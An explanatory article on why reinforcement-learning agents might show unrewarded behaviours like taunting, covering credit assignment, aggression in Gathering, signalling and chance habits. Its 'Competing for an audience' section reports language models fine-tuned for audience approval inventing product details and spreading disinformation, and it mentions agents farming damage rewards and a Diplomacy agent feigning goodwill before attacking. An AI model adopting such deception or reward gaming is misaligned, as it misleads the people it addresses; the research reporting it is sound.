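# Unrewarded social behaviours such as taunting in reinforcement learning agents

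## Competitive training and what counts as an unrewarded social behaviour

Taunting in a game means goading an opponent, or showing them that they are beaten, by an act that does nothing to win the game. The best-known taunt in online shooting games is teabagging, in which a player who has killed another crouches repeatedly over the body while the victim watches. Computer programs sometimes do things that look similar when they learn to play games by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an "agent" improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Onlookers have described such programs as mocking a beaten opponent, toying with it or showing off. Nobody programmed those acts, and they were not part of the reward that the programs learned to maximise.

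A trained agent could crouch over a body only if the game offered a crouch action. Training would also have to make crouching more likely there than elsewhere, or at least fail to remove a habit the agent already had. For the crouching to count as a taunt, the victim would have to be able to see it.

### How an agent learns to compete

In 2017 the AI company OpenAI trained simulated humanoid robots to wrestle in a sumo ring, where a robot wins by pushing the other one out. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* describes the experiment for a general audience, and *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) is the accompanying research paper.

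At each time step a wrestler receives an observation, such as the positions of the two bodies, and picks an action, such as a set of forces on its joints. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network that assigns a probability to every action the wrestler might take. The reward function is the formula that determines the number the agent receives after each step or at the end of a bout. For simplicity, suppose a win gives +1, a loss −1 and every other step 0.

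Training does not try to maximise the next reward. It tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a win ten steps away is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and a win thirty steps away is worth about 0.74. So a wrestler with its opponent off balance at the edge of the ring does better to push at once than to bob up and down for twenty steps first, even if it is certain to win either way. If γ is exactly 1, both choices are worth 1.

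An action's advantage is how much higher its expected return is than the policy's average in the same situation. Many training algorithms, including Proximal Policy Optimization, which OpenAI used for the wrestlers, estimate advantages from large numbers of bouts. They then make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. An action can therefore become common without being mentioned in the reward function, as long as good results follow it more often than they follow the alternatives.

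The wrestlers' opponents were other learning agents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes self-play as training an agent against current or earlier copies of itself. Self-play is convenient because the opponent is always about as good as the agent, but the agent may learn habits that work only against the opponents it has met. OpenAI's wrestlers developed policies that countered one specific rival and failed against new ones, so the team had each agent face several opponents, including policies from earlier in training.

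Sumo with these rewards is also a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain always equals the other's loss. The winner receives +1 whether or not it humiliates the loser, so a taunt can change the return only by changing who wins or how soon.

A humanoid that cannot yet stand will never push an opponent out of the ring, so OpenAI at first gave the wrestlers extra rewards for staying upright and near the centre, then gradually reduced these to zero. Adding such rewards is called reward shaping. A behaviour learned from them can persist after they are removed, so anyone asking whether a behaviour was "in the reward function" has to consider every stage of training.

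### What makes an act a taunt

In research on human competitors, Yip (2018) defines trash-talking as a competitor's boasts about themselves or insults about an opponent, typically made before or during the contest. Most game agents cannot use words, so the definition must also cover gestures. A taunt is therefore an act that is directed at an opponent who can perceive it, expresses superiority or provokes, and does not itself advance the game.

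Each part of this definition excludes some behaviours. A feint in sumo is aimed at the opponent and works only if the opponent sees it, but it is not a taunt because it is a way of winning the bout. Crouching behind a wall to avoid bullets is also just part of playing the game. A victory dance that no opponent can see is at most a celebration.

The history of teabagging shows how much the taunt depends on the victim seeing it. Inverse's *How a simple video game mechanic became esports’ most controversial insult* traces the practice to *Quake 2*, a 1997 shooter with a crouch button, though it relies largely on a reader's comment on another site. Teabagging became notorious with *Halo: Combat Evolved* in 2001. When a player died in *Halo*, the camera pulled back and stayed on the scene for a couple of seconds, whereas earlier games had shown it only for a moment. That gave the killer time to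 squat a few times and know that the victim had watched. A writer for Kotaku Australia with long experience of the series also argues that teabagging can't exist without the lingering camera, because the defeated player has to see it.

Whether a taunt can affect a trained agent depends on what that agent observes. If the environment removes an agent as soon as it is killed, or the agent's observations leave out the other player's posture, it cannot detect that player crouching over its body. The crouching may still look like a taunt to a human watching the recording.

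Players can see a taunt without understanding it. The Kotaku Australia writer recalls that when *Halo 2* players killed him and then bobbed up and down, he first wondered whether they were switching weapons or the game had a fault. He recognised the insult only after seeing it repeatedly. Once players share the convention, a taunt can provoke a strong reaction. Inverse reports that in spring 2018 the arena booed a professional *Overwatch* player after he teabagged an opponent at a league match.

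Observers have much less evidence about why an agent acts, so "taunt-like behaviour" is the safer name for behaviour that looks like taunting but whose cause is not yet known. People who play against agents often cannot tell whether a behaviour is deliberate. One participant quoted in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) watched an opponent jump about until it landed on top of trees, and was "not sure if this was intentional or not".

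A well-known taunt-like case comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by self-play, had a winning position against another engine, Chiron, and could have given checkmate in 20 moves. According to The Wire's *The chess player that mocked her opponent*, it instead did what looked like mockery: it sacrificed its queen twice, promoted a pawn to a piece weaker than a queen, and gave away a rook and a knight before delivering mate. Leela's developers attributed this to a newly added endgame database that could show whether a position was won but not how to win it. Even without that explanation, the case is weak under the definition above, because all of these actions were moves in the game and nothing indicates that any was directed at Chiron as a message.

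### Three meanings of "unrewarded"

Writers on this subject often call a behaviour unrewarded, or say it "emerged" without anyone asking for it. These descriptions can mean three different things.

The weakest meaning of "unrewarded" is that no term in the reward function refers to the behaviour. This is true of nearly everything a capable agent does; the sumo reward, for example, has no terms for grips, stances or footwork. A stronger meaning is that the behaviour has no effect on the agent's average return. The strongest is that the behaviour lowers the return.

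The same act can fall under any of these. Suppose a wrestler bobs up and down before it pushes, and γ is 1, so delay alone doesn't reduce the return. If the win is certain either way, the bobbing has no effect on the return. If it gives the opponent a 5% chance to recover and win the bout, the expected return drops from 1 to 0.90, and the bobbing is harmful. But the movement might help by confusing the opponent. If an immediate push succeeds 80% of the time and a push after bobbing 90%, bobbing raises the expected return from 0.6 to 0.8. The reward function is the same in all these cases and has no term for bobbing.

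Training favours an act that raises the return, so its appearance needs little explanation. An act that has no effect on the return can persist because training does not select against it. An act that lowers the return is harder to explain, since training discourages it. Training may be unfinished, another term in the training objective may favour the act, or the current opponent may differ from those in training. The return depends on the opponent, so an act that was harmless against copies of the agent may lose the game against an unfamiliar opponent.

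A taunt in the strict sense is compatible with any of the three. By definition it does not advance the game directly, but an angry or distracted opponent may make a mistake that benefits the taunting agent.

Claims of emergence often mix these meanings. OpenAI reports tackling, ducking and faking that nobody designed the environment to produce. All of these plausibly help agents win, so they are unrewarded only in the sense that the reward has no specific term for them. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) lists feints and sidesteps among the "emergent behaviors" of an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game about capturing territory, and explains in the same passage that such movements are often beneficial because they confuse the opponent. Neither claim is wrong, but both are evidence only for the weakest meaning of "unrewarded" and do not show that agents pick up gratuitous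 social habits, which is the strongest meaning.

An agent's reward can also differ from the goal of the game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising episodes from AI research, includes the case of *StarCraft II* agents that received reward for the damage they inflicted. Some enemy units can regrow their shields, and the agents learned to leave these units alive until the shields recovered, then shoot the shields down again. A spectator might well call that toying with a victim. It was bad play by the standard of winning battles, but the agents were rewarded for it each time. "Harmful" therefore has to mean harmful to the return that the agent was trained on, which may not be what the players or designers care about.

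### What human players do with spare actions

The most useful classification of such behaviour comes from a study of human players. In *Survey of How Human Players Divert In-game Actions for Other Purposes*, Temsiririrkkul, Sato and colleagues (2017) watched many videos of human play and picked out 50 cases in which the player seemed to choose an action for some purpose other than winning. They wanted to make computer players more human-like, and thought earlier work had focused too narrowly on play aimed at the game's goal. They sorted the cases into seven classes by purpose, starting with the classes most closely tied to the game's main objective.

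| Class | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Alert an ally to danger | Shooting the nearest wall after spotting a sniper |
| Notification | Tell an ally or opponent something | Jumping over an item that another player has overlooked |
| Provocation | Frustrate an opponent from a position of advantage | Crouching repeatedly around a defeated opponent's body |
| Greeting | Say hello, thank you or sorry | Crouching repeatedly at the start of a team battle |
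| Expressing empathy | Invite others to have fun together | Attacking out of range, in the hope that the opponent will copy it |
| Showing off | Look impressive | A showy combination of attacks that costs more than its damage is worth |
| Self-satisfaction | Follow curiosity or self-imposed rules | Climbing to a mountain top that is hard to reach |

Provocation is the most relevant class here. Temsiririrkkul and colleagues describe it as an attempt to frustrate the opponent when the player is ahead and, typically, can keep the lead. The player may add some small, malicious hindrance or deliberately take on a disadvantage. Their examples are the crouching in *Call of Duty* and, in the fighting game *Super Street Fighter II*, punching or kicking the loser's body after the round has finished. Players normally do this for their own satisfaction, but sometimes they do it to lure the opponent into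 a mistake, which is closely tied to winning. So even among humans, provocation includes both tactical acts and acts that don't help the player win.

The survey also shows that a movement alone reveals little about its meaning. Repeated crouching is an insult in *Call of Duty*, but in *Super Smash Bros* it can mean "nice to meet you" or, after bad manners, an apology. Punching the air out of range can provoke an opponent or invite them to join in the fun. The researchers classified cases by what the player seemed to intend. Someone studying a trained agent cannot use this method, because it is unclear whether the agent has such intentions at all.

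The 50 cases are not presented as complete or representative, and the collection cannot show how common any class is. Its discussion of when such acts appear is more useful here. Players need spare time, because a player who is busy surviving does not stop to gesture. The game must also leave room for actions that do not affect the score. Finally, the audience needs to know enough about the game to recognise the act, and a beginner may not understand what someone circling their body is doing. Such acts are rarer in games that hide a lot of information, because the purpose of an action is harder to read.

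The Kotaku Australia writer's memories fit this well, although they are only one player's. Two-against-two *Halo* matches gave players many chances to teabag, because both members of a team were often dead at once and waited a long time to return. In larger matches, a teabagger was more likely to be shot. The practice was nearly universal around rank 20 out of 50. It faded in the 30s, where opponents survived more fights and crouching over a dead one became risky and a waste of time.

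In reinforcement learning terms, spare time and freedom of action both describe situations in which a detour reduces the return little or not at all. Whether a detour has so little effect depends on the state of play as well as the rules. Temsiririrkkul and colleagues write that these acts will not occur in games such as Go, where every move affects the result. Yet in one of their own examples of notification, a Go player who is well ahead deliberately makes a poor move to tell the opponent that resistance is pointless. The example seems the better guide, because a large enough lead leaves room for wasted moves even in a game with no idle actions. Leela's antics against Chiron took place in such a position.

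The same paper ends with an experiment in which simple learning agents came to signal to each other through their movements, which helped them catch a target more often. The paper concludes that actions outside the main objective can arise without human involvement. This signalling belongs with warning and notification, the classes most useful for winning, so the experiment does not support the idea that agents will also start to provoke or show off.

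### How much direct evidence there is

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study in which an agent trained from scratch, without recordings of human play, learned to taunt. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes based on the work of more than 100 researchers, most of them told first-hand for the collection. Such a collection would be a likely place to find a taunting agent, but none of its game-playing agents taunts anyone. This is only weak evidence of absence, because the anecdotes were selected and researchers may not bother to report a wrestling agent that seems to gloat.

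The closest example to taunting here is a friendly gesture by Diplodocus, an agent that Meta AI built for a version of the board game *Diplomacy* in which players may not talk. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, recalls a game in which Diplodocus repeatedly ordered its units to support his. The orders served no immediate tactical purpose, and Diplodocus seemed to be signalling that it wanted to cooperate. Zijlstra let his guard down, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. Like a taunt, the support orders were directed at another player and visible to him, but they expressed goodwill rather than superiority, and they may well have helped Diplodocus win. Its training also drew heavily on human play, so the case does not show that such signals arise from competition alone.

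*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) reports that language models in a debate became more boastful, inflammatory and aggressive when their instructions stressed competition, and boasted only a little without that pressure. But these models had already learned boasting and insults from enormous amounts of human writing, so they didn't have to discover them through competition.

Explanations for taunt-like behaviour are therefore mostly inferences from how training works and from cases that resemble taunting. The act may help the agent win indirectly. Training may credit it with a reward it did nothing to produce, or it may persist because all the available moves win equally well. Intermediate rewards may reinforce behaviour that looks like cruelty or display. The act may change what the opponent does, and an agent that can predict the opponent's reactions may learn to use it selectively. Or the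 agent may have copied it from human players.

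## Acts that no reward names but that help to win

An agent that receives +1 for winning and −1 for losing gets no separate reward for the hundreds of actions it takes during the game. The training algorithm has to distribute credit for the final result across all of them, so an agent can learn to attack, block, stall or signal without being rewarded directly for doing so.

### How the reward reaches such an act

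Many game agents, including the sumo wrestlers, learn by a method based on the policy gradient. A neural-network policy contains a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and θ stands for all of them together. J(θ) is the return that the policy earns on average with those parameters. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to θ raises J(θ) fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

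Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action the agent took, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave that action. The factor ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the parameters that would make that action more probable in that situation. A(sₜ, aₜ) is the action's advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the change. Σₜ adds up the weighted changes from every step of a game, and E averages the totals over many games. The algorithm takes a small step in the resulting direction, plays more games with the new policy, and repeats.

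The reward function enters this formula only through the advantage, a number that does not indicate whether the designers wanted the action. The algorithm does not require the rules of the game either. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the policy's parameters enter the gradient only through the log probability of the actions, so the method works even with a black-box simulator.

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimisation, derives the formula from the probability of a whole game. This is the product of the probability of the starting position, the policy's probability for each action, and the game's probability for each position that follows. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The game's terms do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient. This leaves one ∇ log π term for each action, multiplied by the return of the whole game.

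In that version an action still seems to get credit for rewards that came before it, but these contributions cancel out. Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, gives a short proof. Take a reward r that the agent received before it chose an action. Weighted by their probabilities, the pushes on all the actions it could have chosen add up to

r · Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = r · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = r · ∇1 = 0

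because the probabilities of all the actions always sum to 1. On average, only later rewards change how probable an action becomes. This matters for teabagging, where the crouching comes after the kill. If a shooting game gives points for kills, those points strengthen the aiming and the shot, but they give no support to the crouching that follows. The crouching would have to improve something still to come.

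Training can reinforce an act that only slightly improves an agent's chance of winning. Suppose two equally good agents play a game scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and one of them sometimes steps into the other's path early on. It wins 50% of its games without this block and 53% with it. Ignoring discounting, the expected return is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 without the block and 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06 with it. If the agent rarely blocks, its average return is close to 0, so the block has an advantage of about 0.06. In 100 games with the block, 53 wins raise the probability of blocking and 47 losses lower it. Because there are six more wins than losses, the agent learns to block more often, even though it receives no reward for blocking itself.

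As the agent blocks more often, its average return rises, and the algorithm compares each action with that average. Once the agent blocks half the time, the average is 0.03, so blocking has an advantage of 0.03 and not blocking has one of −0.03. The gap is still 0.06, so training continues to favour the block.

An edge this small takes many games to detect. Every game ends in +1 or −1, so luck easily hides a difference of 0.06. The difference reaches twice its standard error after roughly 2,200 games with the block and as many without it. That is not many for an agent that plays millions of games, but it has to try the block now and then, because an action it never takes earns no credit. Discounting also weakens the effect. With a discount factor of 0.99, a win 100 steps away counts for only 0.37, and the block's advantage shrinks to about 0.02.

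### Prompt serving and stalling in *Pong*

Several of the most useful experiments rely on a different method, Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return it can expect after taking action a in situation s, and it usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step it moves the old estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An action that earns nothing itself but leads to a better situation inherits part of that situation's value. Over many games, value spreads backwards from the win to the acts that prepared it.

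Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train two agents on *Pong*, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. After a point, the player who scored has to press "fire" to put the ball back into play. Pressing it earns no reward. With normal scoring, +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost, the trained agents took about 114 frames on average to restart play. In a cooperative version, where both players lost a point whenever either missed the ball and neither could gain one, the average was 393 frames.

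An agent that never chose to serve would still serve by accident after a little over 400 frames, because a small share of its actions were random. The cooperative agents had therefore practically stopped serving. Under their rewards, play could only lead to penalties, and a postponed penalty counts for less, so they had a reason to delay, though a human player might take this for stalling or sulking. Intermediate rewards gave intermediate serving times. With the penalty for a miss fixed at −1, serving took about 148 frames when scoring earned 0.5, 276 when it earned 0.25, and 408 when it earned nothing.

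The agents' estimates of their return help to explain why they served promptly in the competitive version. A server's expected return rose slightly as soon as it launched the ball. However, Tampuu and colleagues found that these estimates were too high. Both agents estimated a return of about 0.5 in most situations, whereas two equally good players in a zero-sum game should expect about 0. This error may explain some of the prompt serving, since a Q-learning agent repeats whatever it estimates to be useful, even when the estimate is wrong.

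### Removing a rival

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied an openly hostile act, unlike delaying a serve, which is at most rude. In their game, Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a set time. A player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set number of steps. Neither player gains or loses points from a hit, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

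Each game lasted 1,000 steps, and the agents trained for 40 million steps with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often the agents fired, relative to the time both players were in the game. They then varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed player stayed out. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and fired less when apples were plentiful or the rival soon returned. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the firing rate were nearly always increases.

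As a hypothetical example, suppose a player collects 0.2 apples per step while the rival is present and 0.35 when alone, and needs five steps to score the two hits that remove the rival. Removing the rival for 25 steps brings 25 × 0.15 = 3.75 extra apples, and the player loses about one apple by spending time shooting. If the rival stays out for only five steps, the gain falls to 0.75 apples, which is less than the player loses by shooting. If apples are so plentiful that the player collects 0.5 per step whether or not the rival is present, removing the rival gains nothing and the player loses 2.5 apples during the five steps of shooting.

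Changes to the agents themselves also affected aggression:

- Agents with a higher discount factor shot more often, probably because shooting pays off only later, when the rival is gone. With very plentiful apples, though, even these agents did not become aggressive.
- Agents with larger neural networks also shot more. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples.
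- Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience shot less, probably because the extra experience helped with dodging more than with aiming.

The measure of aggression counts misses as well as hits, so a high rate alone would not show that shooting was useful. Stronger evidence is that agents shot more when they had more to gain from it. Gathering is also not zero-sum. When Leibo and colleagues matched aggressive policies against peaceful ones, most of the settings where individual and common interest conflicted were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player did better by being aggressive whatever the other did, but both did better if neither was aggressive than if both were. The beam is still not a taunt, because removing a rival directly helps an agent collect apples.

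Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, tracked how agents used a similar beam during training. In their game, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and an area that players have picked bare stays bare until the next game. One hit removes a player for 25 steps, again with no direct reward or penalty. At first apples were plentiful and shooting only wasted time, so the agents quickly stopped doing it. After about 900 games, they picked apples so efficiently that they ran out in every game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

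Shooting returned after about 1,500 games. Apples were scarce by then, so removing a rival left more for the shooter. The agents later began to shoot when apples were less scarce too, and the total harvest recovered because removed players picked nothing, which gave the orchard time to regrow. In another version, only one agent in twelve could use the beam. It used it to keep the others out of a small territory and collected more apples than they did. The reward function stayed the same throughout, but the value of shooting changed with the state of the orchard and the skill of the other players, so a researcher who stopped after 900 games would have wrongly concluded that the agents had no use for the beam.

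Aggression can also appear where it seems to bring little benefit. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, used Gathering again, with players whose policies were Python programs written by language models. Three times, the model was given its previous program and the average number of apples per player, and rewrote the program. In one example, the program finished off rivals when it could and chased wounded ones. When the model was also given measures of fairness, sustainability and peace, it wrote a program that divided up the territory and never fired.

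Gallego concluded that the fighting wasted actions. But harvests differed little between the two kinds of feedback, at 3.47 and 3.53 apples per step with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 4.58 and 4.59 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. All ten players ran the same program, so when one gained an apple by shooting, another often lost one. The fighting may have come from the instructions, which described the beam as a way to remove rivals and supplied code for aiming it. The case illustrates that an aggressive act in a system that seeks reward is not by itself evidence that aggression raises the reward, although no gradient training was involved here.

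### Movement as a signal

Useful unrewarded acts can also be friendly. Temsiririrkkul and colleagues added signalling experiments to their survey of human players, in which two Q-learning agents searched for a target on a 15 by 15 grid. An agent that left the grid on one side reappeared on the opposite side. Each agent always knew where its partner was but saw the target only within the 7 by 7 squares around itself. The agents received a reward of 100 if both stood next to the target within 100 turns, and 0 otherwise.

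In the first experiment the target did not move. The researchers compared agents that knew only the current positions with agents that also remembered their partner's last two moves. After 3,000,000 games, the agents without this memory wandered chaotically until they saw the target. The agents with the memory searched in a regular zigzag, such as up, left, up, left. When one found the target, it stayed close by and switched to another pattern, such as up, down, up, down. The memory contained no direct information about where the target was, yet it raised the success rate. The gain is 30% in the paper's text but 40% in the graph's caption, and it is unclear whether either figure means percentage points.

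Temsiririrkkul and colleagues interpret the change of movement as a signal, but it could have started as something simpler. An agent that has found the target has to stay near it until its partner arrives, and the partner can learn that this kind of hovering means the target is close. The hovering then both keeps the agent in place and informs the partner, and the experiment does not separate these two uses. In either case, training with the reward produced a pattern of movement that the reward did not specify.

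In the second experiment, an agent could also send an explicit message telling its partner exactly where the target was, but then had to stand still for four turns. The agents used this message in about 70% of games when the target was stationary but in only about 20% when it could run away, although their final success rate was similar. Standing still does little harm when the target is stationary, but four turns can be enough for a moving target to escape. The researchers infer that the agents relied on movement signals instead. The similar success rate supports this only indirectly, because the researchers did not measure how often each agent responded to its partner's movements.

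The agents in both experiments shared the goal of catching the target, so each gained by informing the other. Opponents in a zero-sum game have no such common interest. The experiments did not reproduce provocation, and their agents had no opponent to provoke.

### Competing for an audience

In a more recent case, the unrewarded behaviour consists of words. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for approval in three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages. Another language model then played twenty people with different personalities, who chose the message they preferred. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, but the simulated people saw only the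 messages and could not check them against the product description or article.

In rejection fine-tuning, the simpler of the two training methods, El and Zou took whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred and trained the model to make it more probable. This resembles a policy gradient in which the preferred message has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. Ordinary policy-gradient training would also make actions with a negative advantage less probable and would keep playing new rounds with the updated policy, whereas these models made a single pass over the training data. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's written comments on both messages.

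El and Zou then used GPT-4o to flag harmful content in messages about products, candidates and events that the models had not seen in training. The table gives the percentage of messages flagged.

| Content flagged | Qwen: before | Qwen: rejection fine-tuning | Qwen: text feedback | Llama: before | Llama: rejection fine-tuning | Llama: text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
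| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Most of the rates rose, although no one told the audience to favour deception or populism. In one example, the untrained model did not mention what a watch case was made of. After text-feedback training, it advertised "soft and flexible silicone", a detail absent from the product description. In another, a candidate who had been a "defender of our Constitution" became an opponent of "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. This is closer to trash-talking, but it addresses voters, and there is no evidence that a rival had to hear it for it to work.

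Misrepresentation by Qwen rose by 57% under rejection fine-tuning, but the absolute increase was small, from about 9 sales pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Misrepresentation rose by 5.7% with the method that gave Llama the 6.3% gain.

It is also uncertain how much the deception helped. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches beat those of its untrained version only 0.08 percentage points more often than an even split, yet misrepresentation in them rose by 57%. Llama's social media posts won more often after training, while disinformation in them fell. When El and Zou repeated the work with an audience described by age, income and similar facts, populism and misrepresentation rose again on average, but disinformation in elections did not change and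 unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons with the untrained model's. But the experiment did not test whether the winning messages would still win without their false claims. Training reinforces the whole winning message, so a false detail can become more common along with the phrase that persuaded the audience. The results therefore show that competition for approval can increase deceptive content, but only some of them fit the explanation that deception itself wins approval.

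### Acts that change nothing

The mathematics that explains why agents learn useful aggression and signalling does not explain empty taunts. If a win is certain and delay does not reduce the reward, every available action has the same expected return, so crouching over the opponent has an advantage of zero.

Even if the algorithm used the raw return, crouching would not become more probable on average, because a win would follow both crouching and every alternative. Making one action more probable makes the others less so, and OpenAI shows that these changes average out to zero. Individual batches of games can still favour crouching by chance.

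With a discount factor below 1, delaying a win lowers the agent's return. At γ = 0.99, putting off a certain win by five steps lowers it by about 0.05, nearly as much as the 0.06 that made the block worth learning. Training would favour the crouching on these grounds only if the crouching improved the agent's later prospects enough to outweigh the delay, for example by provoking the opponent into a mistake.

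## Incidental reward, chance habits and moves that make no difference

On average, training does not strengthen an act that has no effect on the result, but such an act can still end up in a trained policy. A short run of lucky games may strengthen it, or it may be one of many equally good ways to finish a game that is already won. Some acts that look useless have a hidden benefit under the rules. Incidental reward is reward that training credits to an act although nobody designed the reward for that act, because the act has a useful side effect or merely came shortly before the reward.

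### Taunts with a side effect

In some fighting games, taunting gives the player a mechanical benefit. In *Street Fighter III: 3rd Strike* (1999), players taunt by pressing heavy punch and heavy kick together, and the benefit depends on the character. Each of Q's first three taunts further reduces the damage he takes from then on. In *Art of Fighting* (1992), taunting drains the energy the opponent needs for special moves.

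An agent could learn such a taunt the same way it learns to block. Suppose a taunt lowers Q's chance of winning by 2 percentage points because it briefly leaves him open to attack, but the protection raises that chance by 5. Training would then make taunting more common.

The agent would time these taunts differently from a human player. It would tend to taunt from a safe distance or after knocking the opponent down, when the risk is lowest. It would stop after the third taunt, because more taunts would add no protection, and it would have no reason to taunt after the final blow, when human players like to gloat. It would taunt just as often at an opponent that could not perceive the gesture. Because the act directly improves the agent's position, it is not a taunt in the strict sense, despite its name in the game.

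### Credit by coincidence

A useless gesture can gain credit by luck. Suppose an agent plays 200 games against an equally good opponent and makes the gesture in half of them. The win rate in each group of 100 games has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 7 points. In roughly one in six such batches of 200 games, the win rate will therefore be at least 7 points higher with the gesture than without it.

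Say the agent wins 57 of the 100 games with the gesture and 50 of the 100 without it. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a single parameter θ control the gesture, so that its probability is p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). In the policy gradient, each game with the gesture contributes (1 − p) times its result, and each game without it contributes −p times its result. The 57 wins and 43 losses add up to 14, while the 50 wins and 50 losses add up to 0. With p = 0.5, the average over the batch is

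(0.5 × 14 − 0.5 × 0) / 200 = 0.035

With a learning rate of 1, θ changes by this amount, and the probability of the gesture rises from 50% to about 50.9%.

The next batch is just as likely to push the probability down. But random pushes rarely cancel exactly, and their typical sum grows with the square root of their number. After 100 updates, θ will typically have moved about 0.35 up or down, which makes the probability of the gesture about 59% or 41%, so the agent has gained or lost a small habit by chance.

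Larger batches reduce this drift. With 20,000 games per update instead of 200, the standard error of the difference falls from 7 points to 0.7, and each random change to θ is a tenth as large. More training also helps if the gesture lowers the win rate even slightly. With 200 games per update and a gesture that lowers the win rate by one point, the average update reduces θ by 0.005. That is much less than the typical random change of 0.035, but the reductions add up while the random changes partly cancel. After about 50 updates, or 10,000 games, the total reduction equals the typical total random change, and after that it is larger. If the gesture has no effect on the win rate, more training does not remove it, because the updates do not lower θ on average.

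A habit becomes harder to change once the agent shows it in almost every game. When the agent gestures in 99% of its games, a batch of 200 contains only about two games without the gesture, which leaves little to compare the others with. Training then pushes against a gesture that reduces reward about 25 times more weakly than it would at 50%, and the effect on the gesture's probability is weaker still. A useless habit can also persist because human players had it. If training includes a KL penalty towards a policy copied from people, dropping the habit increases the penalty.

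Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random, so that agents keep trying alternatives. In the example, the agent would then maximise

pΔ + β · [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

Here Δ is the effect of the gesture on the return, and β sets the strength of the bonus. The maximum is where ln(p / (1 − p)) = Δ/β, so the best probability for a gesture with no effect (Δ = 0) is 50%. The bonus thus keeps a useless gesture from either becoming universal or dying out, and it can even sustain a harmful one. A gesture that lowers the return by 0.06 should appear about 0.25% of the time with β = 0.01, but about 35% of the time with β = 0.1.

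Credit also depends on timing. Many agents have a second network that estimates the return they can expect from each situation. When a reward exceeds the estimate, algorithms such as Generalized Advantage Estimation credit the excess to the actions that came before it, whether or not they caused the reward, and recent actions get the most credit. An action k steps earlier is credited with (γλ)^k of the excess, where γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With the common values γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an action ten steps earlier is credited with 54% of the excess, and an action fifty steps earlier with about 5%.

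In a shooting game, the bonus for winning might arrive a couple of seconds after the last kill. If the agent crouches during those seconds, the learning algorithm credits the crouching with a large share of any unexpected reward. Over many games, standing still or walking around would get as much credit, and the estimates of the return would improve until they predicted the bonus. Coincidence therefore matters most early in training, or when the agent has settled on one act and rarely tries another.

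### Superstition in pigeons and agents

The psychologist B. F. Skinner described a similar effect in pigeons in 1948. He put hungry birds in cages where a hopper offered food at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight birds developed distinct habits. One turned counterclockwise around its cage, another thrust its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner called this behaviour superstition. The food strengthened whatever a bird happened to be doing when it arrived, which made the bird more likely to be doing the same thing when food came again.

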